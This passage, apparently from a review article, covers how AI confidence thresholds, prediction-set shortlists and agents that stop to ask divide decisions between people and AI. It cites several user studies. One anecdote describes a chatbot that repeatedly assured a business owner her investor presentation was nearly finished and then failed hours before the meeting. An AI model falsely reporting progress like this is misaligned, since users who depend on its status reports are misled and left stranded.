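A designer can take the choice away from the user by letting the AI act alone whenever its confidence is above a threshold and passing the remaining cases to a person. A bank might do this with loan applications. The person may never see the AI's confidence, but it determines which decisions reach them.

The following example uses invented numbers for 100 cases. The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the cases it gets wrong more often are also harder for the person, though not to the same degree.

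| AI's confidence | Cases | AI would get right | Person would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| 85% | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 14 |

With the threshold at 90%, the AI decides the 40 cases in the top row and the person decides the other 60. Lowering the threshold to 80% gives the AI another 20 cases, and lowering it to 70% gives it 20 more.

| AI acts alone when its confidence is above | Cases the person decides | Person's accuracy on those cases | Right decisions out of 100 |
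|---|---|---|---|
| No level: the person decides everything | 100 | 83% | 83 |
| 90% | 60 | 78% | 85 |
| 80% | 40 | 75% | 85 |
| 70% | 20 | 70% | 84 |
| Any level: the AI decides everything | 0 | – | 81 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 70% cuts the number of decisions the person makes from 60 to 20, but the total number of correct decisions falls by only one. A designer looking only at accuracy would have little reason to prefer one threshold over another, and might well choose the one that saves the most staff time.

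The person's accuracy drops from 83% to 70% as the threshold falls. Their ability has not changed, but the cases they see are harder. Someone who judged themselves by these results would conclude that they were getting worse, and might start deferring to the AI on the cases they still had. To prevent this, the designer could send the person a few randomly chosen easy cases, or tell them how the AI would have done on the cases they handled. On the last 20 cases, the AI would have got 11 right and the person 14.

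Poor calibration changes how many cases the person decides, even when the rule stays the same. If an update made the AI overconfident by 10 points, cases that should show 85% would show 95% and pass the 90% threshold, so the person's share would fall from 60 cases to 40. This risk is realistic, because in the question-answering tests mentioned at the start, about 18% of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol would have acted on alone under a 90% threshold were wrong.

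The vehicle experiment suggests how such a rule might perform with real people. When the system was highly confident, students who saw the labels chose the right vehicle in about 88% of missions, and the system alone was right in 90%. In the other missions, the students were right about 82% of the time and the system 60%. Letting the system act alone when highly confident would therefore have taken half the decisions away from the students without lowering accuracy. However, the low-confidence missions were easier for the students than such cases would be for people in most workplaces, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, so these missions were no harder for a person than the others.

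The rule also determines when control shifts between the person and the AI, which people may want to decide for themselves. Nargund and colleagues warn that systems that shift control based on their own confidence may clash with users' expectations and lose their trust. When explaining why they switched control, the chess players in their study mentioned the AI's apparent ability, the complexity of the decision and how much control they wanted. A threshold on the AI's confidence does not account for how much control a person wants.

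### Restricting people to a shortlist

A system can also narrow a person's options instead of passing them whole cases. A prediction set is a shortlist of the answers that a classifier rates as plausible. Suppose it gives a photo a 55% chance of showing a dog, 30% a cat and 10% a bear. With a cut-off of 20%, the shortlist is "dog, cat". A photo that is easier to classify might produce a list of one, and a blurred photo might produce a list of four, so people can infer something about the system's confidence from the length of the list.

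The cut-off comes from a method called conformal prediction. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) set it using 120 images with known answers. For shortlists that include the right answer about 90% of the time, they would choose the cut-off that puts the right label on the list for 109 of those images. Aiming for 99% would produce longer lists, which rarely leave out the right answer but help people less.

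The main question was whether people should be free to ignore the shortlist. In the experiment, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers, sorting 1,200 images into 16 categories, such as animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Participants had to choose from the shortlist in the strict version, but in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and pick any category. Without a shortlist, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

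The strict version has an obvious drawback. When the right answer is not on the list, the person is bound to be wrong. If this happened with 10% of images, people would have to get

0.76 ÷ 0.90 = 84%

of the remaining images right just to match what they achieved alone. Even so, people were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive setting that the researchers compared.

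Freedom to leave the list helps only if people can recognise the cases in which their own judgement is better than the classifier's. The result suggests that participants often misjudged this. A display that improved people's knowledge of their own ability could therefore make the lenient version more attractive, because they would leave the list at better moments, but the experiment did not test this.

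The result may not hold for people who know more than the system. The participants, whom Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call experts, were members of the public recruited online, and the classifier was almost 9 percentage points more accurate than they were. A radiologist who outperforms the software could lose much more by being unable to overrule it.

A system can also raise average accuracy while making some decisions worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define harm as a case in which someone would have been right alone but is wrong because the system restricted their options. They developed a way to keep the rate of such cases below a limit the designer chooses, and tested it on people's answers from two studies. Reducing this harm also reduced accuracy to some extent. A designer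 therefore has to decide how many correct human decisions the system may prevent in exchange for higher average accuracy.

### Agents that stop to ask

AI agents carry out a series of actions, such as booking a trip or changing a program, and a designer can make them pause when their confidence is low. A simple rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of an interruption. If undoing a wrong action would take the user 20 minutes and answering a question takes 2, the agent should ask whenever

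(1 − confidence) × 20 > 2,

which means whenever its confidence is below 90%. For an action that takes 200 minutes to undo, it should ask below 99%. This assumes that the user knows the right answer and that the agent is well calibrated. An overconfident agent would ask too seldom, and its user would not see the decisions they had missed.

When an agent asks the user a question, it returns a decision to them, but it still chooses what to ask. For example, "Shall I book the 9:00 or the 11:00 train?" lets the user choose the time after the agent has decided that they will travel by train. In terms of the review's dimensions, the user regains authority at the level of detail the agent selected.

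Simulations in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) suggest that more communication can even increase an agent's influence. The researchers had language models play both the user and the assistant in writing, travel planning and data analysis tasks. In one version, the assistant could act without saying anything, while in the other it had to send a message before each use of a tool, such as a search. The researchers then counted how many of the finished work's requirements each side had introduced, such as a rest after lunch in a day's itinerary.

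Assistants introduced 24.5% of the requirements when they could act silently and 42.9% when they had to send a message first. Writing to the user gave them a chance to propose plans and next steps. When they could act silently, most of their messages came after the action and reported what they had done.

The assistants in these simulations sent messages before every action, whether or not they were unsure, and no real person answered. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if an agent asked only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Measuring that would require records from agents in everyday use, showing how confident they were when they stopped to ask, how often they stopped, and how often users interrupted them unprompted.

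The user's instructions made an even larger difference. When the simulated users gave only vague directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. People may therefore keep more control over the details by stating what they want than by waiting for the assistant to ask.

### Who gets the credit?

The same researchers applied this method to 638 real conversations with chatbots, using language models to trace where each goal and requirement came from. Users did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the kind of task, and the chatbots did the rest. The chatbots rarely set the overall aim, but they introduced 33% of the specific requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Many of the conversations were with older models such as GPT-4, so the shares may be different now.

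Ten people then planned a trip with a language model and rated on a five-point scale how much they and the model had each contributed. After seeing an analysis of their own conversation, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on average and raised the model's by 0.5. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants also changed their views of who had shaped the goals, but not in a consistent direction, and the average rating of their own part in shaping them rose by 0.2 points.

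This suggests that people can be unaware of how much they have handed over, even when they approve of the result. But ten people is a small group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in the analysis may have influenced the new ratings. Even with an accurate account of who did what, people can disagree about who deserves credit. When two graduate students used the tool to review the same student's use of a chatbot in an assignment, one gave the work 0 and the other 100.

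How capable people feel when using AI may depend little on their share of the decisions. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many felt more able to shape their lives because AI helped them finish tasks, organise their thoughts or deal with institutions. The researchers distinguish this broad feeling from the sense of control over a particular action and from any real change in people's circumstances.

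Users who felt this way tended to keep using chatbots after serious errors. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly confirmed that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

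If people keep using AI because of what it seems to make possible, showing them how likely each answer is to be right may affect their choices less than it does in a laboratory. The study can't show how common this is, because all its participants already used AI daily, and people who found that it gave them less say over their lives may have stopped using it. The study also didn't examine confidence displays.

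None of these studies examined displayed confidence, felt control and people's actual share of the decisions together. The French experiments covered the first two, but their published results for the free trials include how often participants were right and not how often the system's recommendation changed their choice.
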